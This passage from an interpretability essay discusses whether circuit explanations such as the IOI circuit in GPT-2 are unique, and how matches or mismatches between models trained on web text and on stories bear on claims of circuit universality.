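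In the second result, two algorithms passed the same causal test perfectly. This is the more troubling result for comparisons between models, because interventions are supposed to show which algorithm a model uses.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first strategy rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. If language models behave similarly, a web-text model might allow fewer explanations than a story model of the same size, because it has more tasks to fit into the same components, but nobody has tested this.

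The problem is probably less severe in language models than in these networks. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added to them, so researchers have few ways to catch a wrong explanation. With IOI, they can vary the names, their order, the number of repetitions and the rest of the sentence. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were as small as those in the XOR network.

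#### Two IOI circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that the problem extends to language models. They searched GPT-2 for a set of edges that could do IOI with every other edge zeroed, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges. The first set had 1,158 edges and the second 1,289. With either set, the model scored the right name higher every time, yet the two sets shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in total.

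Chen and colleagues conclude that both mechanisms are active when the model runs normally, but their own control makes this doubtful. Removing the first set of edges lowered the model's accuracy to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 edges remained. An independent second mechanism should have kept accuracy above chance. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the second set works only when the rest of the model is inactive.

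The circuits also shared more than their low overlap suggests. The same 11 edges appeared in the circuits from all 20 searches, which would almost never happen by chance with circuits this small. Those 11 edges alone gave over 90% accuracy, and three of them gave 86.7%.

The three-edge circuit shows how a set of edges can do a task in a way the model doesn't. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to. With no input to its queries and keys, the head should spread its attention evenly over the sentence. It would then lower the logit of "John" more than that of "Mary", because "John" occurs twice. In the intact model, the head attends mainly to "Mary", the right answer, and makes it less likely.

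Chen and colleagues respond that even these three edges are unnecessary, because they found good circuits without them when they searched separately on each order of the names. But if the right answer is always the first name, a circuit can succeed by copying it, without detecting any repetition. When they searched on a mixture of both orders, they could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy that avoided all three edges.

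#### Does it matter?

One can accept several explanations of a model as long as each one predicts the model's behavior and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues discuss this position and point out that physicists accept something similar, since Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics make the same predictions. This works well enough for a single model but less well for comparisons, because two explanations that agree about a web-text model may disagree about a story model.

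Another option is to choose between explanations by favoring those that are simple, fruitful and hard to vary, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends. An explanation is hard to vary if one couldn't easily change its details and still explain the same facts. But simplicity alone did not single out one explanation in the XOR networks, and Méloux and colleagues ask why one should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it has one more node.

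They think it is more promising to use stricter causal tests, in which researchers must justify leaving the rest of the network out of an explanation. The three-edge IOI circuit would do badly on such a test, since it works only because the rest of the model has been switched off.

The main danger in comparing models is choosing the algorithm after seeing the results. If many algorithms could explain each model, a researcher looking for one that fits both will probably find one. Researchers should therefore write down predictions in advance for the main rival algorithms as well as the one they favor, so that they can check that the rivals fail.

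### How much a match should count

How much a match shows depends on how many good solutions the task has. To use invented numbers, suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the training text has no influence on which algorithm a model learns for some task. If the text has no influence, a model trained on web text and one trained on stories learn the same algorithm. If it does have an influence, the two models still learn the same algorithm with probability $q$, by coincidence or because the task has hardly any other good solution.

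The comparison itself is imperfect. It reports a match 90% of the time when the algorithms are the same, and with probability $f$ when they are different. If the text has an influence, the chance of a reported match is therefore

$P(\text{match}) = 0.9\,q + f\,(1-q)$

If it has none, the chance is 0.9. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the text has no influence, after a match:

| Invented case | $q$ | $f$ | Chance of a match if the text has an influence | Probability of no influence after a match |
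|---|---|---|---|---|
| One easy solution | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.865 | 51% |
| Four equally easy solutions | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 71% |
| Four solutions, but an unspecific test | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 55% |

If a task has only one easy solution, researchers would expect two models to share a circuit for it whether or not circuits are universal in general, so a match teaches them almost nothing about universality. Induction is close to this case. Discovering induction heads in both models would be useful because findings about induction would carry over from one to the other, but it would provide little evidence about whether other circuits are universal.

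IOI is closer to the second case, because it has more than one known solution. A model could avoid the most recent name, or add the first two names and subtract the third, as Adhikari's two-head model does. The steps that the English and Chinese models share are therefore better evidence for universality than another pair of models with induction heads would be.

If circuits overlap heavily even across unrelated tasks, comparing circuits will often show a match between models that use different algorithms. A match is then only weak evidence that two models use the same algorithm.

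Comparing models trained on more corpora would make a coincidental match less likely. With four equally easy solutions and a perfect test, the chance that five unrelated corpora would all lead to the same solution is $(1/4)^4$, or 1 in 256. This calculation doesn't apply to TinyStories and web text, because they are related.

### How much a mismatch should count

A mismatch is evidence that the text had an effect only if it is larger than the mismatches that refits and repeated searches produce when the text stays the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that refits on one corpus have an average overlap of 0.55, and that pairs of a web-text model and a story model would average 0.35 if the text had a substantial effect. Suppose also that the scores in both cases are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.08, which includes the noise from the search.

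| Overlap between a web-text and a story model | Standard deviation | What the result favors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.08 | no effect, by a factor of 4.8 |
| 0.35 | 0.08 | an effect, by a factor of 23 |
| 0.35 | 0.20 | an effect, by a factor of 1.6 |

Given the refits, an overlap of 0.50 is evidence against an effect of the text, though someone who didn't know about them might report that the text had changed half the circuit. An overlap of 0.35 is strong evidence for an effect if the measurements are precise, but it is hardly evidence either way if the search is noisier.

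Using a different search method for each model would systematically lower the overlap, so a fair baseline would require running the refits through the same pair of methods. Even a mismatch that exceeds this baseline shows only that the text affected the circuit as measured. To show that the text changed the algorithm, researchers would need an intervention that has different effects in the two models.

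### Universal across what?

A circuit can be "universal" in at least four senses. Trott defines a model by its architecture $A$, starting weights $\theta$ and training data $D$. The first three senses are that the circuit stays the same when one of these changes and the other two are held fixed. In the fourth, one model uses the same circuit for different tasks.

| Universality across | Comparison that tests it | Example |
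|---|---|---|
| Seeds | refits of one model on one corpus | the five refits of GPT-2 small |
| Architectures | different designs, same text | Pythia and Mamba, both trained on the Pile |
| Corpora | same design, different text | GPT-2 small and the Chinese CPM-distilled, though their training methods also differed |
| Tasks | one model, different tasks | IOI and Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium |

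Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text, and a retrained version of a model uses the same text as the original. A match between circuits in either comparison therefore can't rule out a large effect of training text.

Distinguishing the four can also rule out explanations. Merullo and colleagues found all the main parts of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which learned from the same web text as GPT-2 small. This supports universality across model sizes but is not evidence about universality across corpora. The negative name mover did change roles. It lowers the logit of the correct name in GPT-2 small but that of the repeated name in GPT-2 Medium, as the copy-suppression head does in the Chinese model. This difference can therefore arise even when the training text is the same.

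Models trained on different text might also share circuits because different tasks use the same circuits. A model trained on children's stories rarely has to predict the color of a pencil in a list of objects, but it often has to pick one of several names. If the same heads do both tasks, the model could develop most of the Colored Objects circuit without training on that task. One could test this by removing every passage that resembles Colored Objects from the stories, training a model on the rest, and tracing the circuit it uses for the task.
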